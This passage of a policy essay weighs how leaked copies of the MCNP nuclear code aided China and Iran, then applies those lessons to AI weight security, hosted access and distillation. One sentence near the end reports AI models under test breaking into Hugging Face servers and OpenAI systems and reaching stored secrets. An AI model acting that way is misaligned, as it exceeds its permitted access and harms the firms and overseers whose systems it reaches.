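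Published comparisons suggest that these codes give results close to MCNP's on ordinary reactor problems. Wang (2024), a review of RMC, reports that RMC's results were within 5% of MCNP's in a test with a simulated neutron counter, an instrument that inspectors use to measure nuclear material. In another test, RMC agreed closely with MCNP, Serpent and OpenMC on where energy ends up in reactor fuel.

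Deng and colleagues compared JMCT with MCNP on VENUS-3, a standard test based on an experimental reactor. At four places outside the core, the two programs' results differed by at most 0.94% for neutron flow and 0.59% for photon flow. MCNP calculated k as 0.98638 and JMCT as 0.98918, a difference of about 0.28% (the published table prints 0.24%).

The difference is small but too large to be random error. Each value has a statistical error of 0.00022, so random variation in the difference should be about √2 × 0.00022, or 0.00031, and the actual difference is nine times that. Something else must have differed between the two calculations, perhaps the nuclear data or a detail of the model. If the reactor was running steadily in the experiment, k should have been 1, so both calculated values were more than 1% too low and were closer to each other than to the experimental value.

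A comparison with a working power plant gave a similar result. Deng and colleagues used JMCT to calculate how the Watts Bar reactor in Tennessee behaved when it started up, and compared the answers with measurements and with results from KENO-VI, the American Monte Carlo program in SCALE. The operators measured how strongly one group of control rods suppressed the reaction at 843 units, compared with 898 from KENO-VI and 903 from JMCT. Both programs overestimated the effect of temperature by about half.

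The most impressive figure is harder to interpret. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *SOFTWARE DEVELOPMENT* page reports that NECP-MCX was over 1,000 times as efficient as MCNP on one reactor shielding problem, meaning it could reach the same precision in less than a thousandth of the computing time. But NECP-MCX first ran a different kind of calculation to find which neutrons mattered most to the result, whereas MCNP relied on its built-in method. An MCNP user with a separate program for that step could close much of the gap.

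The developers chose and ran all of these tests themselves, mostly on civilian reactors. The tests are good evidence that China can design and license reactors without MCNP, but they don't show that the codes match MCNP on every problem.

Chinese developers have found another answer to the shortage of source code. *MCPT* describes a rebuilt version of JMCT with seven kinds of interface through which users can add their own features. Its developers make a preliminary estimate that this saves users 30% to 95% of the programming. A user could then adapt the code considerably without seeing most of it, so withholding the source code gives less protection. Nothing public indicates whether China would supply JMCT to Iran.

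Iran has had SuperMC since at least 2019. The researchers who used it on the Tehran reactor praised its accuracy, simple modelling and wide choice of data libraries. They were trying to promote SuperMC, and compared it with the more familiar MCNPX and with figures from the reactor's safety report. They thought the differences might come from modelling errors or the data.

### Iran's own code

Gorwitz and colleagues call the Iranian program a version of MCNP and spell its name both MCPS and MCSP. *A 3-D and Time Dependent Software for Particles Tracking* (2020), the Sharif University doctoral thesis of the program's author, Ghaderi Mazaher, instead presents MCSP as a newly developed code. The name stands for "Monte Carlo dynamic Simulation of Particles tracking". One of the two thesis advisers was Ali Akbar Salehi, the former head of Iran's atomic energy organization.

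MCSP addresses a different problem from the usual MCNP calculation of k, which applies to a fixed arrangement of materials. It follows how a reactor changes over time, for instance as its power rises and the fuel heats up. The thesis describes four variants:

- MCSP-K treats the reactor as a single unit and can't give results for its separate parts.
- MCSP-NOD divides the reactor into blocks, each made of one material.
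- MCSP-Explicit can give results for any part of the reactor.
- MCSP-VGE follows photons and electrons through objects that change shape, which is useful in radiotherapy.

MCSP-NOD is connected to MCNP through its method. In 2019 Ghaderi Mazaher published *Implementation of a dynamic Monte Carlo method for transients analysis*, which used MCNPX to simulate reactor changes. *A new Monte Carlo approach* (Ghaderi Mazaher, 2020) then described MCSP-NOD as a new code based on an approach the team had first tried on MCNPX. The team had openly named MCNPX when using it, so it had little reason to disguise a modified copy under another name.

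On the published evidence, the Institute's description is probably wrong if "version" means a program derived from MCNP, but it would be fair if the word means only an Iranian program for similar work. Only an inspection of the source code could rule out sections borrowed from MCNP.

*Time and Space Dependent Neutronic Calculations Using TDMC Monte Carlo Code* (2008) describes an Iranian program that came before MCSP and also modeled reactors over time. Its results agreed well with standard test problems.

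How good MCSP is remains unclear. Mazaher (2019), in *A time dependent Monte Carlo approach for nuclear reactor analysis*, tested it on three standard reactor problems, C5G7, LMW and TWIGL. These are useful first tests, but MCNP has far more experiments and years of use behind it. Wang credits more than 100 people with contributing to RMC over 20 years. A doctoral student can write a Monte Carlo code that works on standard problems, but one that engineers trust for almost anything takes a large team much longer to build.

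### Whether the controls led to the replacements

Critics of export controls often argue that the controls push other countries to build their own technology, and China's codes look like an example. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU's research team develops physical analysis technology for nuclear reactor core* (2025) presents the "full domestication" of the university's software, from the nuclear database to reactor core analysis, as the achievement of more than two decades of work. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Comments on U.S. nuclear export controls on China* (2025) cites a Chinese analyst's view that the country has made obvious progress in replacing imported nuclear power technology.

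Neither statement shows that American software restrictions prompted the work, and no developer of RMC, JMCT, NECP-MCX or MCSP appears to have said so publicly. The restrictions on SCALE came in 2023, too late to have prompted any of these programs. MCNP was already restricted when Tsinghua began RMC, so that restriction could have prompted RMC, but the timing is weak evidence that it did.

Countries with ordinary access to MCNP write their own codes too. France is developing TRIPOLI-5, which Mancusi, Brun and colleagues expect to replace two existing French programs (*Overview of TRIPOLI-5, a Monte Carlo code for HPC*, 2024). Japan and Finland also have their own. A country with a nuclear industry may want software that its own specialists understand and can change without asking anyone.

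China also had a technical reason to write its own code. Deng writes that many older foreign codes can't make full use of the largest supercomputers, and that Chinese institutes built software frameworks to run such programs on domestic machines. Deng's institute had been modifying MCNP for about a decade before JMCT came out, so it wrote its own program despite having MCNP's source code. Deng, Li and colleagues report in *JMCT Monte Carlo Simulation Analysis of BEAVRS and SG-III Shielding* that China's energy administration and its defence technology programme funded JMCT. Either funder may have worried about depending on an American laboratory, or may just as plausibly have wanted better software.

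The replacements aren't fully independent of American work. Wang reports that RMC reads engineering drawings with DAGMC, an open-source package, and that it uses fuel data based on Oak Ridge's ORIGEN programs. JMCT's developers used a Watts Bar test that follows a specification published by Oak Ridge. Openly published data and test problems probably helped China write these codes more than the control of MCNP hindered it.

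Another leaked copy of MCNP would therefore add little for China. The same is partly true of Iran. An Iranian who wants to calculate k for a reactor can use OpenMC, an extended version of Geant4, SuperMC or possibly MCSP. For many tasks, the best of these programs is nearly as good as MCNP, so denying that person MCNP has little effect and a leaked executable does little harm.

Controlling access to MCNP is more likely to matter where the replacements are weakest, such as on unusual problems they haven't been tested on, or where a user wants to modify a program with MCNP's long record of checks against experiments. By contrast, an old executable of MCNPX mainly saves an Iranian laboratory the trouble of learning another program.

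## Whether the copies have helped weapons work

MCNP can solve some of the problems a weapons programme faces. A user describes an arrangement of materials, and the program calculates how neutrons and other radiation behave in it. Matthew McKinzie of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, told a seminar in 2016 that MCNP could calculate k for "fixed configurations" of fissile material, according to Gorwitz and colleagues.

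The materials in an exploding weapon move, compress and heat up within a tiny fraction of a second, and MCNP doesn't calculate these changes. Designers need other programs to model explosives and metals under extreme pressure, and experiments to check the results. They also need enriched uranium or plutonium. In the survey by Gorwitz and colleagues, MCNP appears mainly in the parts about neutrons, reactors and radiation. The researchers cited in the separate parts on explosives and shock waves used other codes.

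MCNP could also help a weapons programme with routine work. People who handle uranium or plutonium need shielding, radiation detectors and storage that prevents a self-sustaining chain reaction. Civilian engineers use MCNP for all of these, and it would work just as well for a weapons laboratory. A copy could therefore contribute to a weapon even if nobody used it to simulate one.

Some neutron calculations are closer to weapon design. The multiplication factor k compares each generation of neutrons with the last, but it doesn't show how quickly the number of neutrons changes over time. Physicists describe that with a quantity called alpha. N neutrons become N × e^(αt) after t seconds, so the number grows when alpha is positive and shrinks when it is negative. Gorwitz and colleagues describe alpha as important in weapon design, but reactor physicists use it too. Brown (2006) covered both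 k and alpha, with examples from reactor analysis, in a lecture that Los Alamos has made public. A paper about alpha is therefore weak evidence of the work's purpose.

### Modelling in Iran's earlier weapons programme

IAEA inspectors concluded in the *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) that Iran modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004. The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program* reproduces the passage. Most of that period falls within the Amad Plan, Iran's crash weapons programme, which ended in 2003.

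Some modelling continued afterwards. The IAEA (2011) had set out its concerns about possible military work in an annex to an earlier report. The Wisconsin Project's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* lists the main allegations, including modelling of nuclear yield as recently as 2009. Yukiya Amano, then head of the agency, said in an IAEA statement summarizing the final assessment that Iran's activities had not advanced beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and acquiring some technical skills, and that the agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

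The *New York Times* described Iran as actively designing a weapon until 2009. The Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, December 4* objected that the later modelling was fragmented and that such modelling is necessary but not sufficient for a weapon design. That seems right, since a design requires much else.

Amano's summary doesn't name the software, and nobody appears to have shown publicly that it was MCNP. The closest link is the February 2002 paper by A. A. Salehi, N. Vosoughi and M. Shahriari, who used MCNP-4B. Gorwitz and colleagues report that Salehi worked on neutron transport codes with Majid Shahriari, a physicist in the weapons programme who was assassinated in 2010. Majid Shahriari is very likely the M. Shahriari on the paper, which would mean that a leading member of the Amad Plan co-wrote a paper based on MCNP calculations while the plan was running.

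Shahriari also had a reason to want such calculations. In the late 1990s or early 2000s, he and a colleague, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, led a study of reactor accidents for the weapons programme. Israel later found the study's proposal, "Proposal for Non-Industrial Research Project", among the documents it took from Tehran. In it, Abbasi-Davani wrote that the work rested on nuclear reactor theory and was important to the "operating system", the programme's code name for the weapon.

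No public document shows that anyone in the Amad Plan tried MCNP on a weapons problem, but someone probably did. The programme had people who needed neutron calculations, and at least one of them probably had access to the code, though they may have preferred a program of their own. A copy would have been more useful to them than to an Iranian laboratory today, because OpenMC, an open-source alternative, did not yet exist.

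### Section T of the 2015 agreement

In Section T, Iran promised to avoid several activities that could contribute to a nuclear explosive device, including computer modelling. Iran could ask a joint commission to approve certain detonation systems and high-speed cameras for non-nuclear purposes, but Section T had no such exception for computer modelling.

The ban covers "computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices", but it is unclear how that applies to a general-purpose program. An MCNP user writes a file describing an object, and the program calculates how radiation moves through it. If the "computer model" is the file, an Iranian who uses MCNP to study a waste container does not violate the ban, but one who uses OpenMC to simulate a weapon does. If it is any program that could simulate a nuclear explosive device, merely having MCNP or OpenMC might be a breach, and the agreement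 would have outlawed much of the ordinary teaching of nuclear engineering in Iran.

The narrower reading, which covers only simulations of the weapon itself, is more natural. Gorwitz and colleagues lean towards the wider one when they count MCNP's use in modelling weapon effects, but modelling an explosion's effect on a circuit board is different from modelling the device that exploded.

Nobody seriously implemented the section, and it is hard to see how inspectors could have enforced the modelling ban. Inspectors who can count centrifuges still can't tell from outside a university what its computers are calculating.

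The agreement has since collapsed. The United States withdrew in 2018. Britain, France and Germany restored United Nations sanctions in September 2025, and Iran declared the following month that the limits on its nuclear programme had ended. Section T is still useful for showing what Iran once agreed would be suspicious, but it now makes little sense to call a new paper a violation of it.

### What the 157 papers show

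Gorwitz and colleagues concluded in September 2024 that Iran was "likely violating" the modelling part of Section T. Their survey focused on work done after the agreement took effect in 2016.

The 157 papers were selected for their relevance to weapons, so they can't show that such work is unusually common in Iran. A comparison with other countries might. Someone could remove the authors' names and addresses from a few hundred papers from Iran, Belgium and Canada, apply the same criteria to all of them, and see whether a larger share of the Iranian papers met them. If Belgian nuclear engineers wrote about much the same subjects, the Iranian papers would be little evidence of weapons work.

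Readers also can't check how large a part MCNP plays, because the survey's footnotes cite only about half of the 157 papers and the survey gives no count by code. But MCNP appears often enough in the cited papers that it was probably the most common code for neutron calculations.

The table compares the weapons relevance that Gorwitz and colleagues saw in some of the MCNP papers with a more ordinary purpose.

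| Paper | Possible relevance to weapons | Ordinary purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy for breast cancer (2022) | Shielding protects weapons workers | Protecting the patient's heart and lungs |
| Rubber shielding (2024) | Polymer parts in a weapon must withstand radiation | Plugging gaps around a reactor |
| Beta particles in silicon (2020) | Fast switches | Possibly long-lived batteries powered by radioactive decay |
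| Accidents in a power reactor (2021 and 2022) | Programs for accidents can be adapted to explosions | Safety of the type of reactor Iran operates at Bushehr |
| Heavily shielded room for irradiated uranium (2024) | Isotope production can be relevant to making plutonium | Making a medical isotope |
| Critical mass of uranium (2016) | Direct | Reactor physics or criticality safety |

The radiotherapy study is the weakest case. Every hospital with a radiotherapy machine and every laboratory with a neutron source needs shielding. Gorwitz and colleagues also note that one of the study's authors had previously published with a man associated with SPND, the defence ministry research organization that grew out of the Amad Plan. That link is indirect, and it doesn't show that the study's work on a patient's heart and lungs had any use in weapons.

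The survey also used broad criteria outside neutron physics. It includes a paper on how truck tyres grip the road, written with researchers at a Canadian university, because the research used software that can also model the impact of weapon components.

The argument about reactor accidents is better. Gorwitz and colleagues report that Taiwan used a reactor safety code to study nuclear explosions during its former weapons programme, and Abbasi-Davani's proposal shows that Iran planned something similar. But a country with a power reactor has to study accidents anyway, and neglecting to do so would be more alarming than publishing the analysis.

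The 2016 critical mass paper comes closest to weapon design. Three Iranian scientists used MCNP to calculate how much uranium would sustain a chain reaction at a wide range of enrichment levels, including weapon-grade. They presented the work at a conference in Saint Petersburg as a study of reactor efficiency. Some research reactors use highly enriched fuel, and such calculations are a standard exercise in criticality safety, so the subject alone doesn't show what the work was for. Still, an analyst with time to follow up only one of these papers could reasonably choose this one.

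The paper on the shielded room reports calculations of the radiation dose from irradiated fuel targets, made with MCNP6. This code is newer than the copies of MCNPX used in the Iranian shielding and reactor studies described earlier, so at least one Iranian group seems to have had access to a version released in 2013 or later.

The survey contains several mistakes. Besides calling SRIM a variant of MCNP, Gorwitz and colleagues write that a 2018 paper about alpha used MCNP, but its abstract names a code called MC3. They attribute a quotation about shielding a fusion device to an article on the opacity of glass. They also describe one 2017 paper on isotope production as two separate studies. These mistakes don't refute their main argument, but they are a reason to check the original paper before repeating a claim about it.

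### Universities as cover

The strongest argument for suspicion is what Iran's weapons scientists wrote about concealment. In August and September 2003, leaders of the Amad Plan met to discuss how to shrink the programme and hide what remained. Memoranda of the meetings divide the work into "overt" and "covert" activities. Shahriari defined overt activities as those that "could be explained as part of something else", according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*.

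Nearly every calculation by a university physicist, including a shielding calculation, fits this definition very well. The memoranda make it more likely that some academic work served the weapons programme, but they help little in identifying which work.

Masoud Alimohammadi, another senior scientist, told the meeting that neutron research had to stay hidden because they had no explanation for it. He may have meant experiments, since reactor calculations have an obvious explanation. The later plan to hire students for some neutron calculations suggests that his objection did not keep all such work out of universities.

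Links between SPND and universities seem too common to be good evidence that an author's research helped weapons work. According to Gorwitz and colleagues, a defence ministry spokesman said in 2024 that SPND had contracts with 100 universities. He may have been exaggerating, but if he was right, analysts would need to find a connection between SPND and the author's own project, not just the author's employer.

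Albright was discussing shock waves in metal, not MCNP, when he said that a weapons purpose was "not obvious" from the papers. *Researchers*, the VOA article that quoted him (Lipin, 2024), reports that he emphasized the shock-wave modelling. He said the papers did not describe shock waves hitting the core of a weapon. He also thought modelling could save Iran time by reducing the number of experiments, but that too little was known about the programme to say how much.

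US intelligence agencies became more worried in the same period. In 2023 they had told Congress that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed to produce a testable device. In their July 2024 assessment they left that out and said that Iran's activities since 2020 had put it in a better position to produce one. Albright suggested that the computer modelling might have been part of the reason for the change. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would not say which activities it meant, and a spokesperson said that Iran's supreme leader had not decided to resume the weapons programme.

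Ariel Levite, a former Israeli nuclear energy and defence official, offered Lipin three explanations for the research. Iran might have been warning the United States and Israel that it was ready to take the last steps, its leaders might have relaxed their religious ban on nuclear weapons, or enthusiasts might have been testing the limits of the ban. Levite guessed it was a mixture. Under the first explanation, Iran would want foreigners to read the papers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the authors were hiding their purpose.

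### The scientists killed in June 2025

Israel killed almost 20 Iranian nuclear scientists during its 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The Israeli military named 11 of them as senior figures in the weapons programme. The institute found that all 11 had worked for SPND or had ties to it, and that nine had belonged to the Amad Plan. Ten had held university posts. At least three were experts in nuclear coding or simulation relevant to weapons.

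Abdolhamid Minouchehr, Ahmadreza Zolfaghari and Seyed Amir Hossein Feghhi, all of Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran, fit that last description. All three also co-wrote papers cited in the 2024 survey.

Feghhi's paper was *Calculation of neutronic and kinetic parameters of Isfahan Miniature Neutron Source Reactor* (Ghaed Rahmati, Hasanzadeh and Feghhi, 2020). The three researchers used MCNPX 2.6 to calculate how the small research reactor in Isfahan responds to changes. Two of their results were within about 0.5% and 2.1% of the reference values. A third was about 29% off, while two other methods were off by about 18% and 5%. The researchers still concluded that MCNPX was suitable for this kind of problem. Feghhi's name also appears on slides that teach beginners to use MCNP.

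In the 2018 paper on alpha, Minouchehr, Zolfaghari and two coauthors proposed a way to calculate it in fewer steps and without an initial guess. The abstract names MC3, not MCNP, so the paper is evidence that they were skilled at neutron calculations but not that they had a copy of MCNP.

The overlap supports the Institute's case. Gorwitz and his co-authors cited these papers nine months before the war, so the scientists' deaths could not have influenced the selection. But they cited well over a hundred authors, and they listed Feghhi's paper among examples of "commercial applications" rather than identifying him as a likely weapons scientist.

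The public evidence for what the three men did in the weapons programme is also weaker than it first looks. Much of it comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that cited unnamed Western officials. The foundation reported that all three were among Iran's few experts in calculating nuclear yields, and that Feghhi had been in the Amad Plan's small group of computation experts. Feghhi was born in 1978, so he would have been about 25 when the plan ended and five years from finishing his doctorate. He could still have belonged to the group, since the programme drew on universities. The officials may well be right, but outsiders can't check what they told the foundation.

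The deaths may have set Iran's programme back more than the loss of any software could, because a laboratory can copy MCNP in minutes but may need decades to produce someone as experienced as those killed. The Institute for Science and International Security argues that Israel killed the most experienced people, who knew how the separate parts of the programme were meant to fit together. An Iranian official responded that hundreds of scientists could replace them, but the head of Shahid Beheshti University said that filling the gap would take time.

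### Mistaking an author for a weapons scientist

The Institute's profile of Minouchehr appears to confuse him with someone else. It credits him with a study of a plastic and glass-fibre composite, and cites this as evidence of expertise in modelling impacts between weapon components. The study, *Investigating the energy absorption of PA/GF6 thermoplastic composite* (2023), is by Manouchehri, Liaghat and Ahmadi. Its first author, Amir Mohammad Manouchehri, has a master's degree in mechanical engineering from Tarbiat Modares University, whereas Minouchehr was a nuclear engineer of about 60 at another university.

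The abstract in the profile matches the one in the journal, so it is almost certainly the same paper. Manouchehri and colleagues dropped a weight onto sheets of the composite and compared the result with a simulation, because cars and aircraft use such materials. Whoever compiled the profile apparently confused the similar surnames and so credited Minouchehr, who is dead, with a weapons skill. The opposite error, attributing Minouchehr's career to a mechanical engineer with no connection to it, would be much worse.

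Even with the right names, a list of authors would contain mostly innocent people. Suppose that 1,000 Iranian scientists publish neutron calculations and 20 of them also work on weapons. Suppose too that 80% of the weapons scientists and 30% of the others have written at least one paper that an analyst would consider suspicious. The analyst would list 16 weapons scientists and 294 other people, so only about 5% of the people listed would be working on weapons.

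These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any rare activity that resembles a common one. Such a list could still help an intelligence agency decide whom to investigate, because 5% is better than the 2% expected from picking names at random. It would be a very poor basis for sanctions, let alone an assassination. There is no public evidence that Israel chose its targets from journals, and it had the stolen archive and presumably informants.

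Individual papers are even harder to judge by who wrote them. A weapons scientist who teaches reactor physics will also write ordinary papers about reactors, with students who may know nothing about the weapons work.

### What foreign analysts learned from open papers

Iranian publications have helped foreigners understand the country's nuclear facilities. FFI (2011), a report by Norway's defence research establishment, estimated the dimensions of a heavy-water reactor that Iran was building. Its sources included satellite images, similar reactors elsewhere and scientific publications. The researchers then used the estimates to model the reactor.

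Papers can also show who works with whom. Minouchehr and Zolfaghari wrote two papers on neutron transport with Shahriari, and Feghhi published with him in 2007 and 2008. A reader of those journals could have connected all three to a leading weapons scientist well before the war. Shahriari also taught at a university and must have had many collaborators, so the connection would have justified little more than further enquiries.

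Journals are less useful for finding the most sensitive work. Gorwitz and colleagues think the open studies may be only "the tip of the iceberg", because weapons scientists would protect their design codes. A laboratory that used MCNP to design a weapon would have no reason to publish the results, so the absence of such papers is little evidence that it hasn't happened.

Documents that look secret can also come from open papers. In November 2012 the Associated Press published a leaked graph that supposedly showed Iranian calculations of a nuclear explosion. Physicists quickly noticed that it contained an error of a factor of about 10,000. Common Dreams (2012) reported that the graph closely resembled one in a January 2009 journal article available online. The resemblance alone doesn't show whether an Iranian scientist copied the published graph for a weapons study, a student copied it for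 a class, or someone used it to make a forgery.

The killings could make this kind of research harder. During the war, Israel warned a much larger group of Iranian scientists through social media that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. Scientists who do no weapons work might now avoid publishing neutron calculations under their own names, or might leave out which code they used. Analysts would then lose some of their evidence about the weapons programme and the spread of MCNP.

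## What the record predicts for controlled AI model weights

An AI model's weights are like MCNP in several ways that matter for export control. Both are useful for ordinary work, and the United States has tried to keep both from some foreigners. Copying either costs almost nothing and leaves the owner with the original, so a theft can go unnoticed. Like RSICC, a company that sells access to a model can either send customers a copy or let them use the model on the company's computers.

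The history of MCNP suggests five predictions about weights:

1. If many outsiders hold copies of a model, somebody will probably leak it.
2. Hosted access will protect weights better than sending out copies under licence.
3. Replacements will make a stolen copy less valuable.
4. Enforcement will rarely recover weights that have escaped.
5. The public will learn of unauthorized use mainly when the users publish something.

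These predictions come directly from the MCNP record, not from an earlier published comparison of nuclear codes with model weights. Four differences between MCNP and model weights could change them. Developers have never sold thousands of copies of the weights of frontier models (the most capable of their time). Running such a model takes expensive hardware, whereas MCNP runs on an ordinary computer. Weights fall behind newer models within months. A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without the weights, by training another model on its answers.

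### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA. It sent the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially, an arrangement much like RSICC's. About a week later somebody posted the files where anyone could download them.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The leaked version was compressed, which makes a model cheaper to run but somewhat lowers its quality.

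Both leaks fit the first prediction. In each case the developer had given copies to people it had some reason to trust, and one untrustworthy recipient was enough to cause the leak. LLaMA leaked much faster than MCNP is known to have, probably because thousands of hobbyists wanted a language model, compared with the very few who want to simulate neutrons.

But two leaks are little evidence of how often leaks happen. Companies also share weights privately with customers and cloud providers, and nobody reports it when those copies stay secure. The leak rate would be the number of leaks divided by the number of copies shared, and nobody outside these companies knows how many copies they have shared.

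### What 100 copies would mean

Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own computers and those of a few partners. If a frontier model exists in 100 places, and each copy has the same independent chance p of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^100. That chance reaches 50% when p is about 0.7%.

RSICC has distributed 23,000 copies since 2010, so a leak probability of only 1 in 33,000 per copy would give about a 50% chance of at least one leak. With 100 copies of the model weights, each copy could be about 230 times as likely to leak before the overall risk reached the same level. To keep the overall risk down to 10%, the developer would need to hold each copy's chance of leaking to about 0.1%, which is demanding but much easier than policing thousands of laptops.

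The first prediction is therefore weaker for frontier weights. Its logic still holds, but the developer can keep the number of copies small. In its June 2026 statement on export controls, the American company Anthropic described one of its Claude models as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Almost none of those people ever had a copy of the weights, whereas an ordinary MCNP user needs a copy of the code.

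The calculation is a poor guide to deliberate theft. All 100 copies may be protected by the same passwords and administrators, in which case a thief who gets past them once can take the weights, and the other 99 copies add little to the risk. Frontier weights are also a much more attractive target than MCNP because a competitor could save a great deal of money by stealing them.

### How well laboratories guard their weights

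*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American policy research organization RAND, proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A student trying a guessed password |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A hacker using well-known tools against many firms |
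| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | An engineer who takes files to a new job |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | A foreign intelligence service that targets many AI firms |
| 5 | The same agencies' highest-priority operations | A service that spends years and large sums on one model |

RAND advised developers to keep their weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems, which is consistent with the lesson from MCNP. It also judged that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

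Anthropic made one of the more specific public claims in May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4. It said the protections were meant to stop most criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company. That falls short of RAND's level 4. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year used RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect models with various dangerous abilities, but it did not claim that the company had met those recommendations. Both companies have released much more capable models since.

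Insiders are a realistic threat. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and software to a personal account. The files covered the technology for training models, not weights, but the alleged method, copying by an insider, is the one the Palo Verde engineer used to take the power station's simulator.

The attacker might also be an AI model. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and also got into OpenAI's systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets. A thief trying to take weights would look first for secrets such as passwords and keys, though reaching those is different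 from taking the weights.

### Hosted access and the June 2026 shutdown

A US government order on 12 June 2026 showed how quickly a company can move to withdraw a hosted model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm and barred every foreign national from using two of the company's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone.

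RSICC could never do this with MCNP, because thousands of licensed copies would keep working. The second prediction therefore holds up well. Anthropic could also reverse the decision easily. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June and that the company said it would begin restoring access the next day.

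The shutdown was also very crude. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) explains that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so Americans lost access along with everyone else. RSICC can apply a nationality rule because it collects every applicant's citizenships and had about 80 users on its server in 2015. A service with hundreds of millions of users would have to check their passports or, as happened here, switch the model off.

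Anthropic understood the government's concern to be that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. People who doubt the value of controlling MCNP make a similar argument when they point to OpenMC. Anthropic's objection is plausible for the example it examined, but the company had an interest in getting its product back, and the government had not published its evidence.

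Hosting also lets the owner see what users are doing. Anthropic required Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, much as RSICC keeps the inputs and outputs on its server. RSICC has few enough users that a person could read a good part of what they submit, but Anthropic would have to rely mostly on software to find suspicious cases.

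It is unsettled whether using a hosted model counts as an export, a question Khawam raises about the June order. The user receives answers, but the weights are not transferred. With MCNP, access alone can break the rules, but those rules concern a named program under the Atomic Energy Act, and the Commerce Department was acting under different regulations.

### Copying a model through its answers

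Hosting protects AI models less well than it protects MCNP. Someone who runs MCNP on RSICC's server gets numbers about a particular shield or reactor, and could not reconstruct the code from even a million such results. But someone who collects that many answers from a language model can train another model to give similar ones, a method called distillation.

The method has been cheap for years. In March 2023, soon after the LLaMA leak, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to generate 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model and use them to train the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions. The resulting model, Alpaca, answered in a style similar to the OpenAI model's but was far less capable than the best models of the time.

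On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using distillation to extract billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

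According to the agencies, the companies reached the American models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. These methods are more like borrowing an MCNP login than breaking in, because the companies allegedly got ordinary access that was prohibited under the terms of use.

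At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, five billion tokens would cost $100,000. Even if most of the answers turned out to be useless, that would be a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

The accusation against Moonshot is the most striking because of its timing. The agencies say the company took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Fable 5 was new in June 2026, and Anthropic switched it off for more than two weeks that month. If the agencies are right, Moonshot gathered the data and used it within about three months.

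Some of the details about DeepSeek can't be right as printed. The agencies say its copying took place between late 2024 and mid-2025 and connect it to two models, R1 and V3. But their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. R1 came out in January 2025, so the agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models. They also list a "GPT-4 Nano", which OpenAI never released under that name, and probably meant GPT-4.1 nano. The models that Moonshot allegedly used include GPT-oss-20b, which anyone may download from OpenAI for free.

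DeepSeek had already answered a similar accusation from OpenAI. In September 2025, when *Nature* published a paper on R1, the model's developers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. This reply concerns only DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's models, so it doesn't address most of the 2026 accusations.

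American companies can make distillation harder by hiding the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, because that reasoning is especially useful for training. They don't always manage to hide it. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Xint found a flaw that let researchers move hidden reasoning between OpenAI models, which could have made copying cheaper.

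The three agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. The last measure could hurt honest customers. A university that buys many subscriptions and uses them heavily might look like a copier, and it could not easily tell that it was getting worse answers.

Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, weakens the second prediction but doesn't overturn it. A company that steals the weights gets everything the model can do, while distillation produces an imitation that is probably best on the kinds of questions the company asked. If the copying has gone on since late 2024, its results are visible in the Chinese models of 2026, which are very good but still behind the best American ones.

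### Open-weight models as replacements

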